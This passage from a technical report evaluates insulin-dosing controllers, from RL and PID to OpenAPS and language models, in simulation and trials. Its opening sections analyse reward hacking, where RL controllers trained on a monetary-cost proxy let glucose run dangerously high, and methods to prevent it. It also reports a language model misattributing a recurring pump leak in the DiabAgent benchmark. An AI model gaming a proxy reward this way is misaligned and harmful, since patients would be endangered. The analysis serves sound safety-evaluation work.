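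Cost has some merit as a proxy because it includes hospital visits as well as insulin, so a patient in poor health can be expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a *base policy*, an existing controller that behaves reasonably. Here the base policy is a network trained to copy a PID controller, and the two rewards correlate under it. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a controller with a lower true reward than the base policy.

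The table gives their median results over five training runs. The last column is the total divided by 5,760, the number of steps in a 20-day simulated run. This assumes that the totals are plain sums of Magni risk.

| Controller | True reward, thousands | Average risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on money alone | −599.0 | 104 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on money, kept close to the base policy's doses | −73.4 | 12.7 |
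| Trained on money, kept close to the base policy's glucose levels and doses | −47.6 | 8.3 |
| Trained on health risk | −43.4 | 7.5 |

Training the controller on monetary cost alone made its true reward about eight times worse than the base policy's. A constant glucose of about 590 mg/dL would give an average risk of 104. A constant 35 mg/dL would too, but a controller that saves money on insulin is much more likely to let glucose run too high. Nobody with type 1 diabetes could safely spend 20 days at about 590 mg/dL.

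Keeping the doses similar did not help, because small differences add up. The adult in the earlier dosing example needs about 50 units a day. Cutting every dose by 10% is a small change at each step, but it removes 5 units a day, enough to lower glucose by 180 mg/dL according to the correction factor. Laidlaw and colleagues show a case where a controller gives slightly less insulin than the base policy and typical glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

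Their remedy compares the situations that each controller brings about, where a situation is a combination of the patient's state and the dose. They measure the difference with a quantity called χ² (chi-squared):

χ² = average over the new controller's time of (its share of time in a situation ÷ the base policy's share − 1)

Suppose glucose is above 300 mg/dL for 1% of the time under the base policy and 10% under the new controller. Treating everything else as a single situation, χ² is 0.1 × (10 − 1) + 0.9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.99 − 1) = 0.82. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

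true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward. If r is 0.9, the money score in this example must improve by more than 0.39 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any gain in health. If the new controller reaches a situation that never occurs under the base policy, χ² is infinite and the formula no longer guarantees a gain.

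The resulting method trains on the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², and it recovered most of the benefit of training on health risk directly. However, the multiple is hard to choose. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven values on the glucose task, and only three produced a controller better than the base policy. The other four gave true rewards between −93,300 and −164,000, which count as reward hacking by their definition. The −47.6 in the table is the best of the seven results, selected using the true reward, and a developer who could measure the true reward would have less need for a proxy.

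Liu, Sun and Zheng raise the same objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). They train the controller against the least favourable reward that still has a chosen correlation with the proxy, and they pick the correlation without consulting the true reward. For glucose they selected 0.9, which assumes that money and health are closely correlated. Across their tasks, the method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward. These worst-case scores are for the worst reward function, averaged over runs, and don't measure outcomes for the worst patient or the worst night. The method also relies on a network to recognise situations that the base policy never reaches. The network found none on the glucose task, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to detect rare events.

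Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the money reward itself. They compare stretches of simulated treatment from the current controller and a reference controller, and train a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the money reward overrated. Each round on the glucose task uses 1,521 comparisons. Controllers trained on the corrected reward beat the reference on health risk and did at least as well as every alternative tested, but further training on that reward eventually made glucose control worse.

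A program rather than a clinician made those comparisons, using health risk with some random error. After a simulated death all rewards are zero, which is the best possible score when every other reward is negative. A stretch that ends in an early death can therefore win the comparison unless death carries a large penalty. The program also discounts rewards by 0.99 per step, so the first day of a stretch lasting almost a week carries 94% of the weight. Anyone adapting the method for real treatment decisions would need to change both rules.

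All three studies treat Magni risk as the ground truth, but it is also a proxy, and Fox and colleagues had many failures when they chose controllers by it alone. The glucose task is good evidence that training on the wrong score can do severe harm. A true reward close to −43,400 does not establish that a controller is safe, because readers cannot tell from the total how low glucose went or how many patients died.

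### Keeping some measures out of training

An evaluator can detect reward hacking by judging the controller on measures that the developers did not use to build it. The first step is to list every measure they did use, whether in the reward, in tuning or in choosing which version to keep. Improvement on those measures shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence that the patient benefits.

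Fox and colleagues' main results show how much this can matter. They tuned or trained all three controllers below to minimise Magni risk. The risk and the time percentages are medians over ten-day runs.

| | PID, no meal announcements | RL, no meal announcements | PID with meal announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magni risk | 8.9 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 71.7% | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
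| Time above 180 mg/dL | 24.7% | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Failed runs | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

Without meal announcements, RL had 27% lower risk than PID, but only one percentage point more time in range and slightly more time with high glucose. Its main advantage was fewer lows, which Magni risk penalises heavily. RL without announcements also had lower risk than PID with them, although PID with announcements had more time in range and no failures. Both rankings are valid, but an evaluator who saw only the first row would overestimate how much RL had improved control overall.

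The extra measures should differ in kind from the reward. The low blood glucose index has much the same shape as Magni risk at low glucose, so it would add little when testing a controller trained on Magni risk. Better choices are the lowest true glucose in each run, the longest period without insulin, and the total daily dose compared with the patient's usual need. Fox and colleagues' reward does not penalise insulin use, and they warn that a controller could give too much. Checking the total dose would reveal this and also reveal underdosing, as with adolescent#002, whose total was zero instead of 62 units.

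Averages can hide the cases that matter, so the next step is to look at individual traces. The evaluator can rank all runs by the training score and again by each extra measure, then plot glucose, insulin and meals for the runs whose ranks differ most. A run with a good score but a very low minimum glucose may contain a brief, deep low that barely changed the average. A run with no lows and almost no insulin may mean the patient went untreated. The sample should also include some runs with ordinary ranks, because every measure might miss the same fault.

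Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suggests another check. The evaluator calculates the correlation between the training score and an extra measure across runs of an established controller, and then across runs of the new one. In their glucose task, the correlation between money and health broke down after training on money. A weaker correlation is a reason to inspect more traces, but it does not prove harm, because the correlation also weakens when a good controller leaves little variation to measure.

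The scenarios used to test a controller should be separate from those used to train it, as the measures should be. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of training on seven difficult patients, one that repeated a single random sequence of meals and sensor errors and one that used a new sequence each time. The failure rate in testing was 2.05% after training on the repeated sequence and 0.15% after training on varied ones. Testing only on the repeated sequence could have missed most of those failures.

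An extra measure is no longer an independent check once developers act on it. For example, if time below 54 mg/dL rises and developers change the reward and retrain the controller in response, that measure has helped shape the controller. They should still make the change, but the final evaluation then needs at least one measure that nobody has used to choose between versions.

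## Comparing people, conventional controllers and AI on equal terms

Evaluators can only tell whether an AI model doses insulin better than a person or a conventional algorithm if they test them under the same conditions. Changing one condition can move a score by more than the gap between two controllers. The table gives five examples. Fox and colleagues measured the effects on PID and RL controllers, and Li and colleagues measured the effects on Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAPS, an open-source AID algorithm.

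| Change | Controller | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing meals | PID | TIR 71.7% | TIR 76.5% |
| Reporting meals and describing events in words | Claude Opus 5.5, one patient with a leaking pump site | COGI 55.2 | COGI 98.4 |
| Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every four hours | OpenAPS | COGI 56.8 | COGI 71.2 |
| Scaling doses to the patient's insulin needs | RL, four difficult patients | Magni risk 11.2 | Magni risk 9.9 |
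| Training on 200 days of the patient's own data | RL, starting from another patient's network | Magni risk 10.3 | Magni risk 8.0 |

Patients, meals and sensor errors are the easiest to match, because the evaluator only has to reuse the same random seeds. Matching the information each controller receives takes more care. In their abstract, Fox and colleagues report that RL cut median risk by nearly half, from 8.34 to 4.24. Both figures come from controllers that receive meal announcements. RL without announcements had a risk of 6.50, so the reported reduction does not apply to a system that works without them.

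Decision intervals are harder to equalise, since a slow but well-informed controller may be designed to decide only once an hour. An evaluation can run each controller at the interval it would use in practice to find out which system works better, or run them all at a shared interval to find out which makes better individual decisions.

The controllers also need the same dose limits and the same range of actions. A controller that can request a finger-prick test or a new infusion set can find and fix faults that others cannot. If only the AI model has a safety layer, meaning a separate program that blocks or reduces risky doses, nobody can tell whether the model or the layer prevented low blood glucose. Testing every controller with and without the layer would separate the two effects.

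Tuning effort is the condition papers most easily leave unequal. Fox and colleagues searched for the best PID settings for each virtual patient and trained RL on 16.5 simulated years per patient, but set the basal-bolus formula from two standard equations. The last row of the table shows how much tuning matters. PID had a median risk of 8.9, so RL did worse than PID before it had any data from its new patient and better after 200 days. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) equalises the information used for tuning by giving every controller the body parameters of one virtual patient. Each controller then also had to treat a second patient with different parameters. Two patients are too few to rank the controllers, but the design is worth copying with a larger group.

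### The "human" baseline

In most simulated trials, the basal-bolus formula represents the human. *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of it on ten adults and ten adolescents from simglucose. One version uses exact carbohydrate counts, and the other adds errors from a statistical model of how people misjudge meals. Each patient had 1,500 one-day runs per version.

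The errors lowered TIR only slightly, from 71.0% to 69.8% in adults and from 71.4% to 70.2% in adolescents. The average low blood glucose index also fell, from 1.33 to 0.88 in adults, which suggests the simulated errors led to too little insulin more often than too much. Even with errors, the simulated patients announced every meal 20 minutes before eating, which real people often fail to do.

In other ways, the formula is worse than a person. It corrects high glucose only at meals and prescribes no sugar when glucose is low. The formula that Liu and colleagues compared with their controller also kept its carbohydrate ratio and background rate fixed, whereas a person with high glucose after every breakfast would probably change the ratio within a few weeks. Beating the formula therefore shows that a controller is better than a fixed rule, but it does not establish "human-level" dosing.

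Fox and colleagues also compare their simulated results with those of real people, reporting that RL kept virtual patients in range for about 60% to 80% of the time, against 52% "in real human control". The 52% comes from *Carbohydrate intake is associated with time spent in the euglycemic range*, a 2015 study in which Ayano-Takahara and colleagues monitored 33 outpatients with sensors for 48 hours. The patients' average HbA1c was 8.1%, and only 30% used a pump. Their daily lives included exercise and other disturbances that the simulator leaves out.

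This comparison proves little, because the simple formula did almost as well as RL on the virtual patients. Its median TIR was 71.1%, compared with 72.7% for RL without meal announcements, so about 19 of the 21 points that separate RL from the outpatients appear without any AI. In a fairer simulated test, people with diabetes or their clinicians would choose doses for the same virtual patients, using the same information as the controller.

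### DiabAgent: language models against OpenAPS

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published DiabAgent, the largest simulated comparison of language models with a conventional controller in this report. It consists of a method for letting a language model operate diabetes devices, a simulator called DiabetSim and a benchmark called SweetBench. The benchmark has 212 tasks of 72 hours each, built from 32 scenarios that cover awkward meals, leftover insulin, exercise, changing insulin needs, leaking pumps, sensor errors and illness.

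In the main test, no controller received reports of meals or other events. The language models decided every hour, and up to six more times a day when something changed. The conventional controllers decided every 15 minutes. The score was COGI with the narrower range of 4 to 8 mmol/L.

| Controller | COGI | Time at 4–8 mmol/L | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% | 0.4% |
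| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6% | 0.5% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% | 0.5% |
| Basal-bolus formula with extra rules | 63.6 | 38.4% | 0.7% |
| Basal-bolus formula | 61.2 | 33.8% | 0.8% |

The last column is derived from the low-glucose part of the score, so the true averages could be higher if any run had low glucose more than 15% of the time. Claude's lead over OpenAPS comes mainly from keeping glucose in the narrow range for 43 more minutes a day. Their average times below 70 mg/dL differ by about two minutes a day.

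Claude, a general-purpose language model, scored 2.35 points higher than OpenAPS, a purpose-built controller, while deciding a quarter as often. This is a striking result, but the lead is small and several conditions were unequal. OpenAPS gained 2.8 points when Li and colleagues shortened its decision interval from 30 to 15 minutes, and it was still improving at 15. New sensor readings arrive every five minutes, so a faster OpenAPS might well have come first. When both decided hourly, however, OpenAPS scored only 63.2, ten points below Claude.

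Li and colleagues ran a closed-loop controller built on OpenAPS code every five minutes in three extra cases. Claude alone beat it by 8.8, 1.1 and 7.0 points, with no time below 70 mg/dL for either. This is some evidence that Claude's advantage can persist when the controller runs more often, but each case was a single run, and this controller adjusted only background insulin, while the OpenAPS version in the main test could also give small boluses.

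Claude's instructions included the scoring formula and a preference for 5 to 6 mmol/L when that was safe. An evaluator could offset this advantage by tuning OpenAPS's glucose target for the same score. The basal-bolus formula was at a greater disadvantage because it gives mealtime insulin only when someone reports a meal, and no meals were reported. Its result of 61.2 therefore represents a person who never takes insulin for food, so beating it is not evidence of outperforming people.

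The average also conceals large differences between tasks. Li and colleagues give time below 70 mg/dL by scenario for only three examples, chosen as illustrations:

| Patient and problem | COGI, Claude | COGI, OpenAPS | Time below 70, Claude | Time below 70, OpenAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 39 who skips meals and exercises for hours | 85.1 | 77.7 | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Girl of 9 whose sensor reads falsely high | 72.8 | 48.5 | 3.5% | 11.0% |
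| Adolescent girl whose pump site leaks | 47.4 | 66.2 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two cases, Claude checked the sensor with finger-prick tests, requested carbohydrate and lowered background insulin ahead of the time when glucose had gone low on previous days. Li and colleagues say that OpenAPS sets only background rates and small boluses, so part of Claude's advantage may come from having more ways to respond.

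In the third and most worrying case, Claude replaced the leaking infusion set after nearly 13 hours, and insulin delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. When the leak returned on each of the next two days, Claude blamed unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept giving boluses, 59 in all, without replacing the set again. Glucose was in the narrow range only 10.7% of the time. A real patient could have developed DKA, yet the run got full marks for avoiding lows. The score has no term for DKA, severe hypoglycaemia or survival.

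With differences this large between tasks, a lead of 2.35 points is uncertain, and the published averages have no margins of error. If the gap between the two controllers had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 points for 212 independent tasks. It would be larger here because the tasks share 32 scenarios.

The other experiments suggest that information matters more than how often the model decides. In the leaking-pump scenario in the first table, Claude gained 43 points from meal reports and written descriptions of events, but only 10.5 from deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours. In an exercise scenario, the gains were 15.7 and 3.7 points. These tests used one virtual man per scenario and one run per setting.

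Claude also improved when it kept notes on a patient. Over seven days and six scenarios, it scored 71.1 when its notes were erased each night, 74.4 when it kept them, and 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and planned the next. The three-day tasks may therefore understate how well it would treat a patient it had followed for months. A fair test over that period would also require someone to adjust OpenAPS's settings as the patient's results came in.

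### LLM-T1D and the figures behind it

Sarkar published LLM-T1D in July 2026. It fine-tunes two small language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to copy an RL controller and explain each dose in plain language. In adults, LLaMA reportedly achieved 73.5% TIR without meal announcements, 3.7 points more than the 69.8% for the basal-bolus formula with counting errors. However, glucose reportedly fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL, which counted as a failure, in 1.60% of LLaMA's runs, more than four times the formula's rate of 0.35%.

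The figures should not be taken at face value. In a note under the results table, Sarkar describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites the G2P2C paper. G2P2C is an RL controller that extends PPO, a standard RL method. It learns to predict the patient's next glucose reading, uses those predictions to simulate several possible half-hours, and shifts its dosing towards the first dose of the best one. The two papers' results overlap heavily:

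| Group | Controller | TIR | Failures | LBGI | HBGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Formula with errors, both papers | 69.78% | 0.35% | 0.88 | 7.11 |
| Adults | PPO, both papers | 69.12% | 2.79% | 1.64 | 8.14 |
| Adults | G2P2C | 72.69% | 1.62% | 1.58 | 7.36 |
| Adults | LLaMA | 73.50% | 1.60% | 1.04 | 7.42 |
| Adolescents | G2P2C | 64.33% | 1.48% | 1.65 | 13.45 |
| Adolescents | LLaMA | 64.33% | 1.48% | 1.65 | 13.45 |

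LLaMA's adolescent results are identical to G2P2C's, including the standard deviations. Its adult LBGI and HBGI, 1.04 and 7.42, match the medians that Hettiarachchi and colleagues report for G2P2C, while the table shows G2P2C's averages. A different controller would not produce these matches by chance.

The failure rates also do not fit the experiment Sarkar describes. Ten patients per age group with 100 one-day scenarios each would give 1,000 runs per group, so every failure rate should be a multiple of 0.1%. A rate of 1.48% would mean 14.8 failed runs, but it does fit the 15,000 runs per group in the G2P2C study. Sarkar also describes meals at random times, whereas Hettiarachchi and colleagues tested with fixed meals of 40, 80 and 60 g.

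LLM-T1D's table therefore can't be used as evidence of how a language model doses insulin. Even if the results were genuine, the cause of the lower failure rate would be unclear. Sarkar credits the improvement over PPO to the language model smoothing out extreme doses. But the language models' doses also pass through a safety layer, which caps insulin on board and blocks boluses when glucose is falling fast near the low range, and Sarkar does not test PPO with the same layer.

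In the original G2P2C results for adults, G2P2C had 1.7 percentage points more time in range than the perfect-counting formula, without needing meal announcements. However, it failed in 1.62% of runs, compared with 0.39% for the formula. Over 41 simulated patient-years for each controller, that is about 240 failures against 60. In adolescents, G2P2C had both lower time in range and more failures than the formula. The PPO failure rates of 2.79% and 4.9% also appear in the later study by Timms, Hettiarachchi and Suominen, so the three papers are not separate evidence on PPO.

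### Comparing two versions of one controller

When a controller is updated, the narrower question is whether the new version treats patients as the old one did. Screven and colleagues rewrote Trio's dosing algorithm in another programming language and corrected errors. They call two versions *clinically equivalent* if the differences in glucose stay within margins set in advance. Setting the margins first prevents developers from choosing ones that their results already meet. It also keeps them from treating "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence, since a small test can easily miss a real difference.

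Both versions averaged 84.9% time in range in matched runs on the 30 simglucose patients. The patients' settings suited the old version, as real users' settings would on the day of an update. An evaluator comparing rival controllers should instead tune the settings separately for each.

The next test was *shadow execution*, in which both versions calculate a result from a real user's data but only the old one controls the pump. Across eight users, the function that estimates insulin on board gave different results in 0.43% of calls, and the dosing function in 0.07%. In 95 cases, the two versions disagreed about whether the user had more or less active insulin than their normal background amount. This method is safe and uses real inputs, but it cannot show what would happen if the new version controlled the pump.

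Replay fills that gap. From a user's records, Screven and colleagues estimate how much glucose came from everything except insulin:

added glucose = change in glucose + insulin that acted × correction factor

Suppose a person's glucose rises by 10 mg/dL while 0.2 units of insulin act, and their correction factor is 35.7 mg/dL per unit. The insulin alone would have lowered glucose by about 7.1 mg/dL, so food and other influences must have added about 17.1 mg/dL. Both versions receive the same added glucose for 24 hours, and each version's doses determine its next glucose reading.

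Screven and colleagues started replays from the 100 largest disagreements in each of two functions, using 20 glucose records for each disagreement. At least 99% of the paired values fell in the two mildest zones of the error grid, which met their main margin. For insulin on board, the 558,144 pairs are about 3% fewer than 2,000 full days at five-minute steps would give. An evaluator should ask what happened to the missing pairs, because the margin allows only 1% of all pairs to fall outside those zones. The replay also assumes that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by the same amount and leaves out the body's response to a severe low. The researchers say it does not simulate catastrophic failures.

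Their second margin allows the Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) to change by up to 10 points. They acknowledge that it has no precedent and base it on the index's 20-point risk zones. This margin is too loose for a safety test. The GRI formula, which *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults* also uses, adds 3 points for each percentage point of time below 54 mg/dL. An update could therefore increase that time by 3.3 percentage points, or 48 minutes a day, and still pass, although the recommended limit for all time below 54 mg/dL is under 14 minutes a day. If the update also cut time between 181 and 250 mg/dL by five percentage points, the margin would allow an extra 67 minutes a day below 54 mg/dL.

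Averaging makes the margin even looser. If four of 30 virtual patients went from a GRI of 25 to the maximum of 100 and the other 26 stayed the same, the average would rise by exactly 10. There is also no evidence that a 10-point change is harmless, because the index is based on clinicians' rankings rather than patient outcomes, as *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* points out.

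Trio's update would have passed with a narrower margin of 1, since average GRI went from 23.9 to 23.5 and no age group's average changed by more than 0.7. That margin would limit extra time below 54 mg/dL to about five minutes a day if nothing else changed. A stricter test would set a separate margin for time below 54 mg/dL, apply it to each patient as well as the average, and require the whole confidence interval to fall within it. It would also count simulated deaths and long interruptions in insulin delivery, which neither of Screven and colleagues' margins covers.

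## Checking simulated results against trials and daily use

A trial in people tests the whole AID system, including blocked tubing, lost phone connections and users who forget to announce meals. Simulations leave out most of these problems. Human evidence is strong on TIR because every participant supplies thousands of sensor readings. It is much weaker on severe hypoglycaemia and DKA, and there is very little on deaths.

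### Two trials with the same gain in time in range

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) tested Control-IQ, Tandem's hybrid closed-loop system, for 26 weeks in 168 people aged 14 to 71. The comparison group used a sensor and an ordinary pump. Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested the iLet bionic pancreas for 13 weeks in 326 people aged 6 to 79. The iLet needs only the user's weight to start and sets every dose itself. At meals, users enter whether they are eating more than usual, less or about the same. The comparison group kept their usual treatment and used a sensor, and 30% already had a hybrid closed loop.

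Each trial collected about 56 patient-years with the new system and 28 without it.

| | Control-IQ | Comparison | Bionic pancreas | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 112 | 56 | 219 | 107 |
| TIR | 71% | 59% | 65% | 54% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.29% | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe lows | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Severe lows per 100 patient-years | 0 | 0 | 17.7 | 10.8 |
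| DKA cases | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for time below 70 and 54 are means in the Control-IQ trial and medians in the other.

After adjustment, TIR was 11 percentage points (2.6 hours a day) higher with the new system in both trials. This is among the best-established results in the field, and other trials found very similar gains. Tauschmann, Thabit and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, found a gain of 10.8 points in 86 people using a Cambridge algorithm. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven trials, reported a gain of 11.75 points.

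The severe lows are much harder to interpret. The Control-IQ trial recorded none in either group, but by the rule of three this excludes only rates above about 5 per 100 patient-years with the system and 11 without it. In the bionic pancreas trial, the rate was 1.6 times as high with the device, but an exact 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 9, so the device could have halved severe lows or increased them several times over.

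Brown and colleagues calculated that 123 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference in TIR. They enrolled 168 to provide more safety data for regulators, but that was still far too few to detect a difference in severe lows. A trial would need about 440 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10.8 to 5.4 severe lows per 100 patient-years, which means following more than 1,700 people per group for 13 weeks. Detecting a doubling of the DCCT's death rate would take nearly 20,000 patient-years in each group. At the DCCT's rate, the expected number of deaths in either of these trials was 0.1.

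Recruitment makes severe events even rarer in trials. Tauschmann and colleagues excluded anyone with a severe low in the previous six months, and adults with a much reduced ability to sense lows. One person had two severe lows during the run-in, before randomisation, so the comparison does not include them. No participant had a severe low after randomisation. Brown and colleagues set no limits on HbA1c, but only seven of their 168 participants had had a severe low in the previous year.

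Russell and colleagues set a safety margin for time below 54 mg/dL, which the bionic pancreas would meet if it added less than 1 percentage point. But the comparison group's median was 0.2%, so a device could have raised this to nearly 1.2%, above the clinical limit, and still passed. The result was far inside the margin, with an upper confidence limit of 0.04 extra points, or about half a minute a day. Yet there were more episodes of severe hypoglycaemia with the device. That may well be chance, but it is a reason to count severe events rather than rely on an unchanged percentage of low readings.

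### A possible excess of ketoacidosis

Pooling trials makes rare events easier to study. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 901 participants. AID raised TIR by 11.5 percentage points. The risk ratio for severe hypoglycaemia was 1.70 (confidence interval 0.63 to 4.60), so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% lower risk to a risk 4.6 times as high.

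Seven young people using AID had DKA, against one in the comparison groups. The published ratio is 2.24, with an interval of 1.13 to 4.42, which would make the increase statistically significant. That interval looks too narrow for eight cases. The usual approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio is:

√(1 ÷ 7 + 1 ÷ 1) = 1.07

With a standard error this large, the interval around the estimate of 2.24 runs from about 0.3 to 18, or from an eighth of the estimate to eight times it. A simpler check uses the share of participants assigned to AID, which was 58% across all 11 trials. If AID made no difference and the same share applied here, at least seven of the eight cases would fall in the AID groups by chance about 9% of the time. The result is a warning that deserves follow-up, but it does not prove an increase.

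Edris, Mohamad and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, reviewed ten trials in 888 children and adolescents and were less concerned. They write that neither severe lows nor DKA clustered consistently in the AID groups. This is reasonable for severe lows, since the three trials with events in both groups had nine events with AID and five without. It does not hold for DKA, because all five cases that their table assigns to a group were in people using AID. Most of these cases come from trials that Steiman de Visser and colleagues also included, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

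Edris and colleagues attribute the DKA cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as intended, rather than to the algorithm. An infusion set is the tube and small cannula that carry insulin from the pump into the body. If it blocks or comes loose, the pump may record doses that never reach the body. The DKA cases in the Control-IQ trial and in Tauschmann and colleagues' trial both followed such a failure. To support their explanation, Edris and colleagues cite three trials that had one case each, but not the trial that had two.

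Set failure can explain a higher rate of DKA than in people who inject insulin, because they have a long-acting reserve. It explains less when the comparison group also uses pumps, as in the trial with two cases, because their sets fail too. Registry data from Germany and neighbouring countries also show a higher rate than in other pump users. Among almost 14,000 young people using pumps with sensors, the DKA rate was about 1.7 per 100 patient-years with a hybrid closed loop and 1.0 without one, while hypoglycaemic coma was less common with the closed loop. Doctors and families chose the treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the sample is much larger than in the trials. The results suggest that AID may reduce hypoglycaemic coma while increasing DKA, possibly because people who rely on automation respond later when glucose keeps rising.

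Counts of milder events are easier to misread, because the two groups in a trial often report them under different rules. Russell and colleagues recorded 244 adverse events with the bionic pancreas and 10 in the comparison group. High glucose accounted for 214 of the 244, nearly all from infusion-set failure. But only the bionic pancreas group had to report set failures, and only that group received ketone meters. Time above 250 mg/dL was lower with the device. In the Control-IQ trial, where both groups had ketone meters, the closed-loop group reported 17 adverse events and the other group reported 2, yet ketones exceeded 1.0 mmol/L on 0.07% of days in the closed-loop group and 0.15% in the other. An evaluator should give more weight to measures that both groups collected in the same way.

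### What daily use adds

Studies of daily use can follow thousands of people, but they usually lack a randomised comparison. The largest prospective one for Control-IQ is CLIO, described in *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran it entirely online, asking 3,157 new users aged six and over about severe lows and DKA every month for a year. They then compared the rates with 2016–2018 data from the T1D Exchange, a US registry.

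| Events per 100 patient-years | CLIO | T1D Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Severe lows, adults | 9.8 | 29.5 |
| Severe lows, ages 6–17 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| DKA, adults | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| DKA, ages 6–17 | 1.9 | 12.8 |

These differences are large even though CLIO defined severe lows and DKA more broadly than the registry did, which should have produced higher rates. CLIO counted a low as severe if the person was confused and needed help, whereas the registry required a seizure or loss of consciousness. For DKA, CLIO required treatment in a healthcare facility, whereas the registry required an overnight hospital stay.

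Other features of the comparison favour Control-IQ. The CLIO researchers followed up reported events and excluded 1,194 surveys, for example because the person had not needed help or because the pump data showed no sign of the event. The registry figures come from unchecked survey answers. If each participant contributed a full year, CLIO's rates amount to about 295 severe lows, compared with about 810 at the registry's rates. The number of excluded surveys is more than twice the difference of about 510. Most of these surveys probably described events that the registry would not have counted either, but checking only CLIO's reports makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

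The two groups were also studied in different periods. CLIO began in 2020, when sensors had become common, and 87% of its participants had used one before. In the registry, people with pumps and sensors already had fewer severe lows and less DKA. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sensors rather than automation.

Tandem, which makes Control-IQ, employed some of the study's authors and found participants through its customer database. Its staff also helped to follow up reported events, although a university team analysed the data and a university physician reviewed the decisions. The follow-up left out 566 eligible people, 15% of those enrolled, because they uploaded no closed-loop data within 120 days. This group would include anyone who gave up quickly after a bad experience.

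To match the registry, CLIO counted no more than one severe low per person in each 90 days. Graham and colleagues cite a six-month study of 558 people using Loop, an open-source AID system. The study recorded 51 severe lows in 35 people, or 18.7 per 100 patient-years, and no DKA. Loop's rate is about twice CLIO's, but part of the difference may come from CLIO's counting rule, because some Loop users had several severe lows.

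Selection is most serious when the outcome is survival. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed 9,451 users, all with more than 12 months of data after starting the system. Anyone who died or stopped using it during the first year was left out. The data can show how glucose changed among people who kept using Control-IQ for a year, but they cannot be used to estimate survival over that year because everyone in the sample survived it. CLIO has a milder form of the same problem, since a person who has died cannot complete a monthly survey.

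National registries linked to death records avoid this. Among about 18,000 people with type 1 diabetes in Sweden's National Diabetes Register, followed for nearly seven years, pump users had 27% lower mortality than people who injected insulin. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups, but doctors may still have offered pumps to people who were healthier or more involved in their care. Follow-up ended in 2012, four years before the first commercial AID system, so the result applies only to pumps without automation. A comparable study of AID would need to follow each person from the day they start treatment and keep them in the analysis even if they stop.

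### Events that happen while the loop is off

Researchers running trials and surveys also have to decide which events to attribute to the system. Thabit, Elleri and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks*, pooled two studies in which 40 people spent one period with a closed loop at night and another without it. Two adults had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period. Both had a history of not sensing hypoglycaemia, and in both cases the loop had stopped an hour earlier because it lost its wireless link to the pump.

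The algorithm had predicted low glucose and suspended insulin before the link failed. Thabit and colleagues suggest that exercise earlier in the day contributed to one event, and that the other person probably gave themselves too much insulin while changing an infusion set overnight. If so, the algorithm's last decisions were correct and it caused neither low.

Both events should still count against the system in the main comparison, because patients use the whole system, including a wireless link that can fail at night. Someone choosing between AID and an ordinary pump needs to know how often people come to harm with each, including when the equipment stops working. Randomisation also loses its value if researchers remove events from one group for a reason that cannot arise in the other, such as the loop being off, since an ordinary pump has no loop.

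Insulin can act for up to five hours, so whether the loop was on when a low began is a poor guide to the cause. A low that begins an hour after the loop stops may result from doses the loop gave while running, and a low soon after the loop restarts may come from a manual dose.

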